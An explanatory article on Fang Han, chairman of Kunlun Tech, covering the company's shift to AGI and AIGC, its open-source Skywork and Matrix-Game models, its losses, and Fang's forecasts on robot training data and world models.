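# Fang Han of Kunlun Tech on AGI, open-source models and the AI race

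## Fang Han, Kunlun Tech and the AGI mission

Fang Han (方汉, born in 1974) is the chairman and chief executive of Kunlun Tech (昆仑万维), an internet company whose shares trade in Shenzhen. Kunlun Tech owns most of the Opera web browser, runs short-drama and karaoke apps, and builds AI models called Tiangong in Chinese and Skywork in English. It calls its core strategy "AGI and AIGC". AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions vary. AIGC, AI-generated content, is the usual Chinese industry term for text, images, video, music and games made by models. Much of the argument over Fang's record arises because the company does not clearly separate AGI, a level of ability, from AIGC, a kind of product.

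### From collider electronics to Chinese Linux

Fang has a degree in modern physics from the University of Science and Technology of China. The reporter 齐 (2026) gives the fullest account of his career after that in *昆仑万维去年巨亏15.95亿 总经理方汉降薪但仍有94.32万*. In 1995 he worked at the Institute of High Energy Physics in Beijing, where he looked after the electronic instruments of the city's electron–positron collider. In 1998 he joined the software company TurboLinux as a senior engineer on its Chinese version of Linux. He then worked at AsiaInfo and at Qianxiang, the internet group later known as Renren, before joining Kunlun Tech in March 2008. He served there as deputy general manager, director and chief technology officer, and became general manager on 31 May 2021. On 11 September 2023 he replaced Jin Tian as chairman while remaining general manager. The investor site Zonebourse also lists him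 as a director of Opera from 2018 to 2019.

"Early engineer of Chinese Linux" is about the right description of Fang, though Chinese reporters like to give him a grander title. 赵 (2026), in *昆仑万维CEO方汉押注AI业绩怎样？*, calls him the 奠基人 of Chinese Linux, literally the person who lays a foundation, which English versions tend to translate as "founder". But 齐 credits Fang with a senior engineer's post and names no distribution or component that he started. Cliff Miller co-founded TurboLinux, where Fang later worked, in 1992 and brought commercial Linux to Japan and China during the 1990s, according to Splashtop. Xteam, a Beijing rival, advertised itself as the firm that launched the first Chinese version of Linux in China, in a release carried by Linux Today as *New Launch of XteamLinux 3.0 International Version*. The same site reported 100,000 copies sold in four months. Debian's *Start work on Free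 Software project*, a Taiwanese contributor's notes, instead credits the Chinese Linux Extension with being first. Xteam's claim is advertising and the Debian notes are one person's recollection, so it remains unclear who came first.

### The company and its founder

Zhou Yahui founded Kunlun Tech in March 2008 as a games business. 中金公司's *中国国际金融有限公司关于北京昆仑万维科技股份有限公司股票上市保荐书*, part of the 2015 listing papers, lists Zhou as controlling shareholder and Fang as one of the other shareholders. The company moved from browser games to mobile games in 2012. It then bought Opera in November 2016, the card-game company Xianlai a month later, and the karaoke app StarMaker in January 2018. Games fell from about a third of revenue in 2021 to 4.33% in 2025, according to 钛媒体's *昆仑万维用AI“以旧换新”*, a contributed analysis from August 2026.

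The largest business to replace them was the browser company Opera, of which Kunlun Tech holds 68.68%. Opera brought in 4.38 billion yuan in 2025, according to 虎嗅's *昆仑万维AI业务ARR突破8亿美元 市场迎来估值重估时刻* (2026). The Tiangong AI segment brought in 2.37 billion, mostly from short drama, which was three and a half times its revenue the year before. StarMaker brought in 1.06 billion. The AI segment's share has since risen quickly. In the first nine months of 2026 it brought in 4.32 billion yuan out of a total of 8.94 billion, according to the company's announcement in 每日经济新闻's *昆仑万维三季报出炉* (2026). Customers outside China supplied 8.71 billion of that total, or about 97%.

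Fang's and Zhou's titles don't make clear who steers the company. Fang chairs the board, and in August 2026 he presided over the meeting that approved a plan to list in Hong Kong. Zhou has no seat. 赵 reports that he ceased to be a director when shareholders renewed the board in July 2026, but *James Yahui Zhou*, the biography on Opera's investor site, says he left in May 2021 and doesn't mention a return. Either he rejoined in between or the July report described an old absence as a new one. The biography still describes Zhou, who is Opera's executive chairman, as Kunlun Tech's controlling shareholder. In March 2026 he also presented the group's AGI strategy in public, as chairman and chief executive of Tiangong AI. A controlling shareholder doesn't need a board seat to have influence, because he has the most say in who the directors are. Fang runs the company and speaks for it most often,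 but he has said that he and Zhou talked through the choice of AI together, and nothing in the ownership suggests that he could reverse it alone.

### The turn to AI

钛媒体 dates the slogan "All in AGI and AIGC" to the end of 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and treats it as a company announcement; 赵 (2026), in *昆仑万维两年巨亏31亿 董事长方汉却说“大厂” 走错了路 这是说谁？*, attributes it to Fang. On 25 February 2023 the company told investors that it would release a Chinese counterpart to ChatGPT within the year, together with a partner, Singularity AI (奇点智源). DoNews' *昆仑万维*, a running archive of company news, reports that Tiangong opened to invited testers less than two months later, on 17 April, as a language model with on the order of a hundred billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

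A week before the launch, the company billed Tiangong 3.5 as the first Chinese model "truly" to achieve emergent intelligence. Emergence here means abilities that small models lack and that appear once models grow large enough, such as arithmetic over several steps. There is no agreed threshold for emergence, and Baidu had shown its chatbot, Ernie, a month earlier. To support the claim of being first, Kunlun Tech would have needed to name a test and show that Tiangong passed it and Ernie failed. The announcement, as DoNews reported it, includes no test, so it is best read as launch publicity.

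It was also the company's publicity, and DoNews does not attribute it to Fang or quote him on the launch. Speaking about larger rivals on other occasions, he has said that the contest to become a platform will be harsher in the AIGC era, and that money alone will not preserve a technical lead because users are not yet that loyal. He has also said that AI erodes the platform value of the big internet companies. Together, these remarks amount to an argument that a mid-sized company with a good model has an opening if the incumbents' captive users are worth less than they were. But disloyal users are just as free to leave Kunlun Tech, which then has to keep paying to replace them.

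The reception in the business press was cold. By late June 2023, one headline in the DoNews archive reported a 40% fall in the share price and raised the question of a crisis. In July another writer judged that Kunlun Tech could hardly use large models to break out of its slowdown, and in August a third asked whether Tiangong could save a company whose profit had dropped by more than 40%. Judging by the headlines, these writers were more interested in the business than in whether intelligence had emerged in the model.

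Kunlun Tech was also not yet "all in". It still had a new-energy business, which the board decided to shed only in November 2023, two months after Fang became chairman. 赵 writes that the board did so on Fang's strong recommendation. This is the clearest case of a strategic decision attributed to Fang, though the attribution rests on a journalist's account.

Zhou presented the plan in its current form, which he called a "3+1" structure, on 27 March 2026 at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing. *2026中关村论坛:昆仑万维发布三大世界级AI模型 构建“3+1”AGI生态架构* (李, 2026) reported that four leading models would support three AI-native platforms and one "super agent". An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task in several steps using tools. Zhou pitched this one as a general operating system for content creators. By August the company was describing the March strategy as "4+3", for four models and three platforms.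 The agent product continued, but the formula no longer included it.

### What "AGI" means in the strategy

In the October 2026 version of its strategy, Kunlun Tech says it will deepen "AGI and AIGC" using four kinds of model (video, music and audio, game worlds, and text with other media), which feed three "platform economies" in short drama, music and games. The strategy does not define AGI. ITBear's *昆仑万维完成换届方汉身兼两职，海外扩张却连年亏损股价走低* (2026) lists "AGI and AIGC" as a line of business, alongside news distribution, the metaverse, social entertainment and games.

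Kunlun Tech's AGI mission can look like a brand name for a range of content products. All three platforms sell entertainment. At the March forum, Fang forecast that a billion creators might one day use AI models to make content for seven billion people, which could happen without AGI. The company is weakest in general-purpose text models, the part of its portfolio closest to AGI in the ordinary sense. 钛媒体 reports that Tiangong was outside the top ten of SuperCLUE, a Chinese-language ranking of models, in August 2026. The Tiangong app had 3.06 million monthly users in June, against roughly 130 million for DeepSeek. Selling other developers access to its models earned the company 65 million yuan in the first half of 2025, less than 2% of revenue. It also resells access to GPT, Claude and Gemini. The article calls Kunlun Tech a "middleman" because it buys model output from one set of giants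 and advertising from another, and makes its money on the margin.

The same article suggests a financial motive for the label. Hong Kong investors value a company that looks like pure AI more highly than one that mixes AI and card games. On 10 August 2026, the day of the Hong Kong plan, Kunlun Tech announced the sale of its 99% stake in Xianlai, which was profitable, for 750 million yuan. It had paid more than 3.5 billion yuan for the business. The company said it was selling to concentrate on AGI and AIGC, according to 每日经济新闻's *昆仑万维：拟7.5亿元出售闲徕互娱股权* (2026). The board also proposed removing online games from the parent company's registered scope, which does not mention artificial intelligence before or after the change.

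Fang's statements in July 2026, by contrast, sound much more like a research programme. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he declared 2026 the first year of the world model, a model that predicts how an environment will change in response to actions. He said the industry's main problem was shifting from generating content to understanding the physical world and interacting with it. The account in 中华网's *直击WAIC最高规格专场峰会* (2026) is company publicity, but the position is plainly his. Interviewed afterwards for 钛媒体's *对话昆仑万维方汉*, he disagreed with the common view that the model race is settled and the work now lies in applications. He argued that building only applications is dangerous because you do not know when the next model will absorb what your application does. Kunlun Tech has acted on some of this by incubating a chip designer, Aijie, and a robot company, Riemann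 Dynamics (黎曼动力), neither of which is an obvious investment for a company interested only in selling soap operas.

Still, Fang is arguing for owning models, and a company can do that with a good video model. His case for world models is also partly commercial, since he expects them to become basic infrastructure for the games industry within three to five years. To show that AGI is a research goal and not just a label, Kunlun would need to state a result that counts as progress towards AGI and is neither a product release nor a leaderboard ranking. The March plan, as reported, includes no such result. AGI therefore looks more like a label in the strategy documents and more like a research goal for Fang himself. The two readings are compatible if AGI is the distant goal of a model-building effort that entertainment is supposed to fund.

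### What the turn has cost

Entertainment has not yet paid for it. The annual figures below come from 赵's article of 23 July, and the 2026 figures come from 齐 (2026), *昆仑万维财务总监张为年薪111.75万元 超过董事长方汉*.

| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit attributable to shareholders (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.850 | 1.547 |
| 2022 | 4.736 | 1.153 |
| 2023 | 4.915 | 1.258 |
| 2024 | 5.662 | −1.595 |
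| 2025 | 8.198 | −1.593 |
| January–September 2026 | 8.937 | 0.003 |

DoNews gives the 2025 loss as 1.726 billion yuan and does not explain why this differs from the figure in the table. Chinese companies publish several profit figures, and DoNews may have used one that includes outside shareholders' part of the subsidiaries' losses or leaves out one-off items.

Kunlun Tech made a tiny profit for 2026 only because of its second quarter, when it made 1.975 billion yuan. It lost 887 million in the first quarter and 1.085 billion in the third. The second-quarter profit came largely from the chip business Aijie. Outside investors put money into Aijie, diluting Kunlun Tech's stake until it lost control. Accounting rules then required Kunlun Tech to revalue its remaining stake and record the difference as a gain, although no customer paid that money. This gain made up most of the half-year's 1.479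 billion yuan in investment gains, according to 金融界's *昆仑万维：上半年同比扭亏* (2026). Without one-off items, Kunlun Tech lost 457 million yuan in the first half, as 第一财经's *昆仑万维：上半年净利润10.88亿元 同比扭亏为盈* (2026) reported.

AI does not account for the whole loss either. 虎嗅 blames falls in the market value of the company's investments as well as spending on model research and on winning drama viewers, and DoNews attributed the first loss, in 2024, to bad investments. But the company does spend heavily on winning viewers. Selling expenses reached 4.18 billion yuan in 2025, about half of revenue, and 5.82 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 65% of revenue. If users are as disloyal as Fang has said, the company may have to keep spending to win them. Cash flow from operations turned negative in 2025, at minus 736 million yuan. It was positive again in the third quarter of 2026, at about 266 million,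 which is the best evidence so far that the business might one day support itself. Zhou says Kunlun Tech will be able to make a profit "if it wants to" in 2027 or 2028 and will certainly make one after that. Fang has been vaguer, saying that how much you earn is unimportant but being able to earn matters a great deal. His own pay fell from 3.27 million yuan in 2023 to 943,200 in 2025.

The most common criticism is that the company does too many things. In the 28 July article, 赵 describes the strategy as casting a wide net and says resources are badly diluted across video, music, social apps and games, with only the short-drama platforms having any real success. Fang had addressed a similar point in an earlier interview, when he was asked whether the company would have to choose between computing power, models and applications. He said it certainly would, and that it would start with fields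 where its models were ahead and fitted its existing businesses, naming music and video.

Fang has mostly cut businesses outside AI. Kunlun Tech left new energy in 2023 and is now dropping its card games. The only large AI business to leave its accounts was the chip designer, because outside investment diluted Kunlun Tech's stake. The company added to its other AI products in 2026, with a third drama app and, according to 第一财经's *昆仑万维2026上半年营收同比增长43.55%至53.59亿，全栈AI战略进入商业兑现期* (2026), a device for recording meetings.

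## The case for open-source models

At a Beijing conference in December 2022, where Kunlun Tech presented its first set of generative models, Fang gave his reasons for opening models. Open Source For You's *The Whole Set Of AIGC Algorithms And Models Are Now Available* (2022) reports that he called open source the "soil" of the AIGC ecosystem. He said the company wanted to help a community grow around open algorithms and models, and to make the technology easier to use and learn. His brief remarks imply that if anyone can access the models, more people will use and study them, and the field will develop faster as a result.

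Whether that follows depends on what the company releases. Open-source software has source code that anyone may read. For AI models, the term mostly means open weights, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). The developer publishes the trained parameters, and users can run the model on their own machines or fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular task. The developer may still keep the training code and data private. Fang's two aims therefore need different releases. Using a model requires only the weights and a licence, while learning how to make one also requires the training code and data, or at least a detailed account of both. A community can build on weights alone but will struggle to find out what went wrong in training.

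Fang did not explain what Kunlun Tech would get in return. He also didn't mention Chinese AI or his Linux years, though he may have done so elsewhere. Others have linked both to open-source models. Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, argue that American export controls pushed Chinese developers towards openness. Short of the best chips, these firms released their weights so that researchers worldwide could improve the models and overseas cloud companies could run them. In an interview summarised by 雷达Finance in July 2026, Kai-Fu Lee, chairman of the Beijing AI company 01.AI, said that in any industry the leader prefers closed systems and the runner-up prefers open ones, because whoever is behind needs the crowd's help to catch up. He gave Windows and Linux as one example.

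Open-source models are less like Linux than the comparison suggests. A Linux programmer can read a faulty line, correct it and send the correction back for everyone to use, but nobody can read a single model parameter that way. People who fine-tune a model usually end up with a separate model, and their work benefits the original developer only if they publish it and it turns out to be useful.

### From the first release to Skywork-13B

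The 2022 announcement covered models for images (SkyPaint), music (SkyMusic), text (SkyText) and programming (SkyCode). An early Skywork account on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed only SkyPaint, SkyCode and SkyTextTiny, with no datasets. Kunlun Tech counts SkyMusic among five projects it "opened" that December, so "opened" may sometimes have meant opened to users rather than open-sourced. The company was also using other people's open work from the start. SkyPaint was adapted from Stable Diffusion, an open image model, according to the code page of Singularity-AI, the partner company that released SkyText.

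Skywork-13B, from October 2023, is a much better fit for Fang's aim of helping people learn. Kunlun Tech published a base model and a chat model with 13 billion parameters each. It also released test data, more than 150 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, and copies saved during training, so others could follow how the model's abilities developed. In *Skywork*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) complained that many organisations publish only the weights and withhold what others need to reproduce the models, which they said hampers the field. The second-to-last of the paper's thirty authors is "Han Fang", presumably Fang himself. If so, he put his name to a stricter standard than open weights, although the wording may not be his.

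The release met that standard only in part. The full collection of text contained more than six trillion tokens, so the public portion was at most about 2.5% of it. In the last stage of training, about a fifth of the material came from exercises and exam questions that resemble common benchmarks. The team disclosed this but doesn't list the exercises or the training code among its releases, and outsiders can't repeat that stage without the exercises. Such material can raise benchmark scores substantially. When the team trained a weak early copy on just one billion tokens of it, the copy's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 6.9 to 40.7, while it got worse at predicting ordinary text.

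Wei and colleagues also showed that outsiders can learn something about a model's training from its weights alone. They measured how well various models predicted GSM8K's training problems and its test problems. A model that has seen neither should do about equally well on both. Alibaba's Qwen-14B did much better on the training problems, with a gap of 0.61 in prediction error, compared with 0.04 for Skywork-13B. The researchers inferred that Qwen-14B's training had probably included those problems or similar ones, though they would have needed its training data to confirm this.

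### Building on DeepSeek

Kunlun Tech drew on other developers' open work for Skywork Open Reasoner 1, or Skywork-OR1, in May 2025. This is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. He, Liu and colleagues started from two open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, as they describe in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025). DeepSeek had made both by training Alibaba's Qwen models on the output of its own reasoning model, R1. Skywork acknowledged on the model's page that the training code was a modified copy of verl, an open project. The maths and coding problems came from public collections.

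The team used reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, sixteen in the team's baseline experiment, and a program marks each one right (1) or wrong (0). Each answer then gets a score relative to its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four of sixteen answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The right answers then score about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58, and training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all sixteen are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare. The team therefore dropped problems that the starting model always or never solved, which left about 37% of the problems for the larger model. It also raised the answer length limit in stages and kept the answers varied, because models whose answers became uniform early ended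 up scoring worse.

The larger model's average score on two years of the AIME, an American maths competition, and the coding test LiveCodeBench rose from 57.8% to 72.8%. The smaller model's rose from 43.6% to 57.5%. The larger one beat the full DeepSeek-R1 on both years' maths tests and roughly matched it on coding. The larger model's initial 57.8% came free from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Kunlun Tech added the other 15 points. This is good evidence for Fang's claim that openness lowers the threshold, though the company it helped in this case was Kunlun Tech itself.

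In return, the company published the weights, the training code and the training problems. The European Open Source AI Index's *Skywork-OR1* entry confirms all three, but records that the base model's pretraining data is undocumented and that the finished model has no stated licence. Outsiders can therefore repeat Kunlun Tech's training but not the pretraining that preceded it, and a cautious company might hesitate to build a product on a model without a stated licence. Zhou, but not Fang, is one of the report's authors.

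### Matrix-Game and Solaris

Matrix-Game, a world model for games, is the clearest case of outsiders building on something Kunlun Tech released openly. It takes a starting picture and a player's key presses and mouse movements, and generates the video the player would see next. AI云科技汇's *昆仑万维WAIC专场论坛* (2026), a company-side account of the July forum where Fang spoke, describes the series as open from version 1.0 to 3.5.

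"Open" seems to cover different things in different versions. The weights of 3.0 are on Hugging Face, and *Fight World Model* (2026), a paper on generated combat, cites them there. For 3.5, the company announced that the "core architecture" was open and gave the address of a code repository under the name of its robot company, Riemann Dynamics. An architecture is only the design of a network, so anyone who has just the design must still train it. Kunlun Tech had gathered more than five million video clips from over 1,200 game scenes, but it didn't offer those in the announcement. The repository may hold more than the company announced.

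The company also reported, correctly, that Saining Xie's group at New York University had built its model Solaris on Matrix-Game 2.0. In *Solaris*, Savva, Michel and colleagues (2026) started from the weights of 2.0, adapted its architecture and left the component that compresses video frames unchanged. Matrix-Game 2.0 handled a single player, who could only move and look around. The team first trained it on more than 2,000 hours of human Minecraft play, to cover the game's other actions, and then on 12.64 million frames of bots playing in pairs. The hard part is making the two players' views agree, so that when one places a block, the other sees it.

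To find out how much the single-player start mattered, the team trained another version without it. In the building test, a separate AI model judged that the watching player could see the finished structure in 20.8% of cases with the single-player start and in none without it. In a test of whether a player who turned away and back would see the other player again, the scores were 62.5% with it and 29.2% without it. The two versions scored almost the same on simple movement. But the version without the single-player start also wasn't trained on the human gameplay, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from Matrix-Game itself.

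Solaris needed Matrix-Game's weights and design but not its data, because the team collected its own two-player footage. The team then published its code, data and models, which Kunlun Tech can now use. This is how Fang's "soil" is supposed to work. In its publicity, the company calls Solaris the world's first multiplayer video world model, but Savva and colleagues credit an earlier one, Multiverse, which simulated one race track from *Gran Turismo 4*. The company also says that Light Interaction, a project by NVIDIA and Zhejiang University, was built on Matrix-Game 3.0. Its other two examples, from NVIDIA and Adobe, used Matrix-Game models only for comparison, which suggests that researchers take the series seriously but isn't reuse.

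### Where the line runs

Kunlun Tech launched two music models, Mureka v9.5 and O3, at the same forum. The company-side account gives a repository for Matrix-Game but mentions no download for either music model. It doesn't cover the company's video models, so it doesn't show whether the best of those is closed too. Fang's reported remarks at the forum and his 2022 statement don't explain the difference between Matrix-Game and the music models.

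Lee's rule that leaders close their models and followers open them fits Mureka, which the company calls the strongest music model in China and one of the top two in the world. The rule doesn't explain why the company opened its series of world models for games, a field in which it claims Chinese models lead the world.

Revenue seems a better explanation. Mureka is a finished product for people who want songs. Yicai Global's *China’s Kunlun Tech Unveils Two AI-Powered Music Products* reported that, at the launch, Fang called the market promising because users of content and entertainment apps are more tolerant of AI-made material. Matrix-Game has fewer obvious buyers for now, but it attracts researchers who can improve it. If revenue is the reason, the line between open and closed models will probably move once world models start to make money, which Fang's forecast for the games industry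 puts only a few years away. The narrower wording for version 3.5 could be an early sign of this or just loose drafting.

The company's own programmers, however, work with closed tools. In February 2026 the company sent an internal letter requiring all staff to use OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, according to a summary by DoNews. It made AI coding part of performance reviews, and staff who fell short risked being among the bottom 5% to 20% to be cut. The summary also includes a 50% gain in development efficiency, but it is unclear whether this was a result or a target.

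The letter is consistent with Fang's view, since one can think that open models widen access and still buy the best tool for the job. But it suggests that management thought the closed tools were enough better to justify making them compulsory, even though Kunlun Tech makes and publishes its own coding models. Requiring them also exposes the company to two American suppliers, either of which could raise prices or cut it off. DeepSeek can't do that with the models behind Skywork-OR1, because Kunlun Tech already has the weights. This protection from suppliers is a good argument for open models, though Fang did not make it in 2022.

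### Revenue and misuse

An open model earns its developer little directly, because anyone can run it without paying. Shao and Graylin reply that most users would rather pay for a hosted service than manage the chips, security and maintenance themselves. That is plausible, but the money may go to a company other than the developer, as it would with the two hosts they name, Groq and Fireworks. People's Daily also lists agent platforms and fine-tuning services as sources of revenue.

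These replies work best for a developer with more demand than it can serve, because other companies' chips are very useful to it. Moonshot AI, for example, stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Kunlun Tech sells so little access to its models that it does not have this problem. Chinese open models have passed ten billion downloads, by the industry ministry's count, but Kunlun Tech is not among the developers that People's Daily singles out, which are Moonshot, Tencent, DeepSeek, Meituan and Alibaba.

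Kunlun Tech's return would have to be indirect, and some of it may come through hiring. The *2050 Research* page, for its AGI research arm, displays open-source projects alongside published papers and advertises salaried PhD places in Singapore. Fang's remark about entertainment also suggests that the apps can earn the money instead of the models. This would be more convincing if the apps ran on the open models, but in music the company seems not to have released its model.

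A developer also can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. A company that hosts its own model can block an abusive user or fix a flaw for everyone at once, but it can't do this for copies it has released, and users can train away the refusals it built in. Shao and Graylin treat misuse as a reason for the United States and China to agree on safety rules. Such rules might change what developers release in future, but they wouldn't recover copies people already have. Fang did not address the problem in his 2022 statement, when the models in question generated pictures and continued stories.

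The models Kunlun Tech has opened so far probably pose little danger. A maths and coding model from 2025 and a game-video generator add little to what a malicious user can already get from stronger open models. The objection would matter much more if the company got near AGI, because its openness policy would then apply to a model that could do serious harm.

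## AGI timing, the China–US race and AI risk

The two fullest reports of Fang's views in 2026 are 钛媒体's interview and AI云科技汇's account of his speech at the July forum in Shanghai. Neither gives a date for AGI or defines it. 李 reported that Fang's contribution to the launch of the AGI strategy in March was the forecast about a billion creators, which also had no date. He may have named a year in earlier interviews, but these sources contain no series of AGI forecasts to check for changes over time.

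Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has shortened his AGI forecast. According to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, he long held that AGI was at least five to ten years away, cut this to three to five years at the start of 2026, and told the *Wall Street Journal* in October that it was two to three. His test for AGI is whether an AI that knew only the science from before 1901 could derive Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity, without hints. Not everyone accepts a bar that high, and 程 jokes that the AGI "next door" had already arrived a month earlier. Hassabis's latest forecast can still be checked by late 2029.

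Fang came closest to describing an AGI milestone in his July speech. He said that robots would have to predict the consequences of an action before taking it, and that competition would move from single tasks to general ability in unfamiliar surroundings. A robot that could do this anywhere would have much of what people mean by AGI. Fang didn't say when this would happen, but he gave dates for the amount of data he thinks it will take.

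### Ten million hours by the end of 2027

Fang's slogan for 2026, "the first year of world models", is hard to check. PR Newswire's *The First Year of World Models* (2026), a Kunlun Tech press release, says the phrase "is not a marketing slogan" but gives no way to test it. "World model" also has no agreed meaning, as 机器之心's *世界模型到底是什么* (2026) pointed out in September. The forecast Fang gave 钛媒体 after the forum is much easier to check because it has numbers and deadlines.

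Fang first compared embodied AI (AI that acts in the physical world through a robot or other device) with self-driving cars. Older self-driving systems used separate programs to recognise objects, predict their movements and plan a path. In an end-to-end system, one network turns camera images directly into steering and braking. Fang said that self-driving had converged on this design, citing FSD, Tesla's driving software, and that embodied AI would do the same. He reasoned that only an end-to-end system keeps improving as developers scale it up. He then compared embodied AI with video models, which he said made little progress for years until developers trained them on two billion 15-second clips.

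Two billion clips of that length total 30 billion seconds, or about 8.3 million hours, which is presumably why Fang treats ten million hours as the threshold for robots. In July 2026, he estimated that the leading firms had 100,000 to 200,000 hours. He said one of them might reach a million by the end of the year, and that a leading firm would very likely pass ten million by the end of 2027.

That is a fifty- to hundredfold increase in about seventeen months. Fang hedged the first milestone more than the second, with good reason, because it requires faster growth. To reach a million hours by December, a leading firm had to double its data roughly every two months. To go from one million to ten million in a year, it would have to double its data only every three and a half months.

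Fang's starting figure looks about right. Kunlun Tech's robot company, Riemann Dynamics, trained its first model, Riemann-1.0, on more than 232,000 hours of data, according to AI云科技汇. That is slightly above his range for leading firms. 机器之心 reported in September that Motus2, from a team led by the researcher Zhu Jun, used about 130,000 hours of first-person video and just over 100 hours of robot data. Both totals are far below the million hours that Fang thought possible by the end of 2026.

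### The price of an hour

Robot data is expensive because someone has to operate special equipment to collect every hour of it. Developers either record a real robot at work or use UMI, a method in which a person performs the task with a handheld gripper fitted with a camera. Fang said either method costs at least 500 yuan an hour, and sometimes one or two thousand. Data-collection gloves used to cost more than 100,000 yuan each, and their price fell to a little over 10,000 only this year.

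His alternative is what he calls heterogeneous data, such as phone or chest-camera video of people's hands as they work. Such video costs about 50 yuan an hour, and Fang expects the price to fall to 10 yuan in 2026 or 2027.

| Price of an hour (yuan) | 10 million hours (yuan) | 100 million hours (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (robot or UMI data, at the cheapest) | 5 billion | 50 billion |
| 50 (video of people, July 2026) | 500 million | 5 billion |
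| 10 (Fang's forecast for video) | 100 million | 1 billion |

For the same amount of data, the cost falls fiftyfold. A 钛媒体 heading presents this as a fall from 50 billion yuan to 100 million, but the first figure is for 100 million hours and the second for ten million, so part of that saving comes from using a tenth of the data. Switching from robots to video of people has already cut the cost tenfold, and the remaining fivefold fall depends on Fang's price forecast.

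That forecast looks optimistic. Even with cheap cameras, ten yuan (less than two US dollars) is unlikely to cover an hour's wages, and recording ten million hours would take 5,000 people filming themselves full-time for a year. The price makes sense mainly if people wear the cameras while doing jobs that someone else already pays them for. Developers would then need employers' permission, and employers might charge more once they saw what the footage was worth.

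The hourly price doesn't matter much for Fang's ten million hours, though. At 50 yuan an hour they would cost 500 million yuan, less than a tenth of what Kunlun Tech spent on selling in the first nine months of 2026. The price matters more at 100 million hours. These sums exclude data cleaning and the computing power for training, and 钛媒体 counts data cleaning, money and hardware among the real barriers to entry.

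### Can robots learn from video of people?

The saving depends on video of people being able to replace robot data. As evidence, Fang said that adding a lot of heterogeneous data to Riemann-1.0's training helped the model generalise and made it much better at folding clothes, which developers had thought needed UMI data. The interview gives no figures for the improvement. Motus2 is better evidence that video can supply most of the training data, since it used about 1,300 hours of video of people for every hour of robot data. But its developers still included the robot data, and Riemann-1.0 also used UMI demonstrations and recordings from several kinds of robot.

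Some robot data is probably necessary to connect what a model has seen on video with what a robot can do. Video of someone folding a shirt shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they grip, and it contains no commands for a robot's motors. A robot's hand also has a different shape. Cars were an easier case, because a carmaker can record the steering and pedals along with the video while its customers drive.

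Several of Fang's competitors share these doubts. 虎嗅's *世界模型六小龙论坛* (2026) summarises a panel that six robotics and world-model companies held at the same conference on the day of his speech. Two of the panellists, Xia Zhongpu and Wang Hao, said they were 90% confident that models trained on video without physical signals have a serious problem understanding the physical world. A third, Shen Yujun, predicted that touch would separate world models for robots from video generators. Fang expects cheap cameras with motion sensors, but these record hand movement but not touch. The panellists' objection applies only partly to Riemann-1.0, which also had other data.

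Fang and the panellists all have a commercial interest here. The panellists' companies are mostly in robotics, while Fang has said that Kunlun Tech's ability to train on video "should be the highest in the industry", as 赵 reported. If robots can learn mostly from video, a video company is well placed to build them.

A test by the company Einsia AI gives the sceptics some support. It examined whether models follow physical laws when they generate scenes such as a falling ball or light striking a mirror, and the best score was 57, according to 机器之心's *Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考* (2026). Current models can make such scenes look sharp and smooth without getting the physics right. If the leading video models have passed Fang's turning point, as his account implies, then millions of hours were enough to produce convincing pictures but not reliable physics.

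Hours are also a crude measure of training data. Kunlun Tech's Matrix-Game 3.5 used little more than 10,000 hours of its own training video, about an eight-hundredth of the amount Fang cites for video models. This was enough because the team adapted an existing video model and labelled each frame with the camera's position and the distance to objects. Fang's forecast makes no distinction between an hour of this labelled footage and an hour of unlabelled phone video.

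### Errors over many steps

Even with good data, robots may not improve the way video models did. A flaw in one second of a generated clip spoils that second, but a robot that gets one movement wrong has to start the next from the wrong position. Zhou Zhihua, a computer scientist at Nanjing University, said in a speech at Fang's forum that world models used to support decisions have long suffered from errors that grow with the square of the number of steps.

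A simple case shows where the square comes from. Suppose a robot has a small chance ε of going wrong at each step, and never recovers once it has. By step t, the chance that it has gone wrong is about tε. Over a task of T steps, the expected number of bad steps is then roughly

ε × (1 + 2 + … + T) ≈ εT²/2

If ε is one in a thousand, a ten-step task has about 0.05 bad steps and a hundred-step task has about five, so a task ten times as long has about a hundred times as many bad steps. If the robot could correct itself at once, the hundred-step task would have only εT, or 0.1, bad steps.

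More data should make ε smaller, but errors would still grow with the square of the number of steps. If each tenfold increase in data halved the error rate (an assumption, since Fang gives no rate), going from 100,000 hours to ten million would cut ε to a quarter. A robot could then handle tasks only twice as long for the same number of bad steps, compared with four times as long if errors grew in proportion to the number of steps.

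Zhou Zhihua said his team had achieved that slower growth by "distribution matching", which means training a model so that the overall pattern of its predictions resembles reality. He also described a way to cut the data required by a factor of √T, so a hundred-step task would need a tenth as much. AI云科技汇 doesn't report under what conditions these results hold. If they carry over to household robots, better methods could help as much as a lot of extra video.

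The companies on the panel estimated that raising the success rate from 90% to 99% doubles the cost, and that going from 99% to 99.9% doubles it again. A firm could reach ten million hours of training on time and still have a robot too unreliable to sell. Fang's forecast would be more useful if it included a success rate, such as how often a robot with a million hours of training finishes a household task in a home it has never seen.

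### Where China leads and where it doesn't

Fang thinks China is the best place to collect all this data. He told 钛媒体 that China is the main producer of the necessary equipment and that nobody can beat its manufacturers on hardware costs. He expects cameras for recording manual work to become much cheaper, as car radar did. China also has the most complete range of industries and a large service sector, so it can supply recordings of an enormous variety of tasks.

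The hardware half of this argument is the weaker one, because Chinese manufacturers export, and an American laboratory can buy the same cheap cameras unless either government stops it. The variety of Chinese industry is a stronger point, because a foreign company can't easily buy access to thousands of Chinese workshops. It could look for workers in India or Mexico instead, but would probably find fewer kinds of factory close together.

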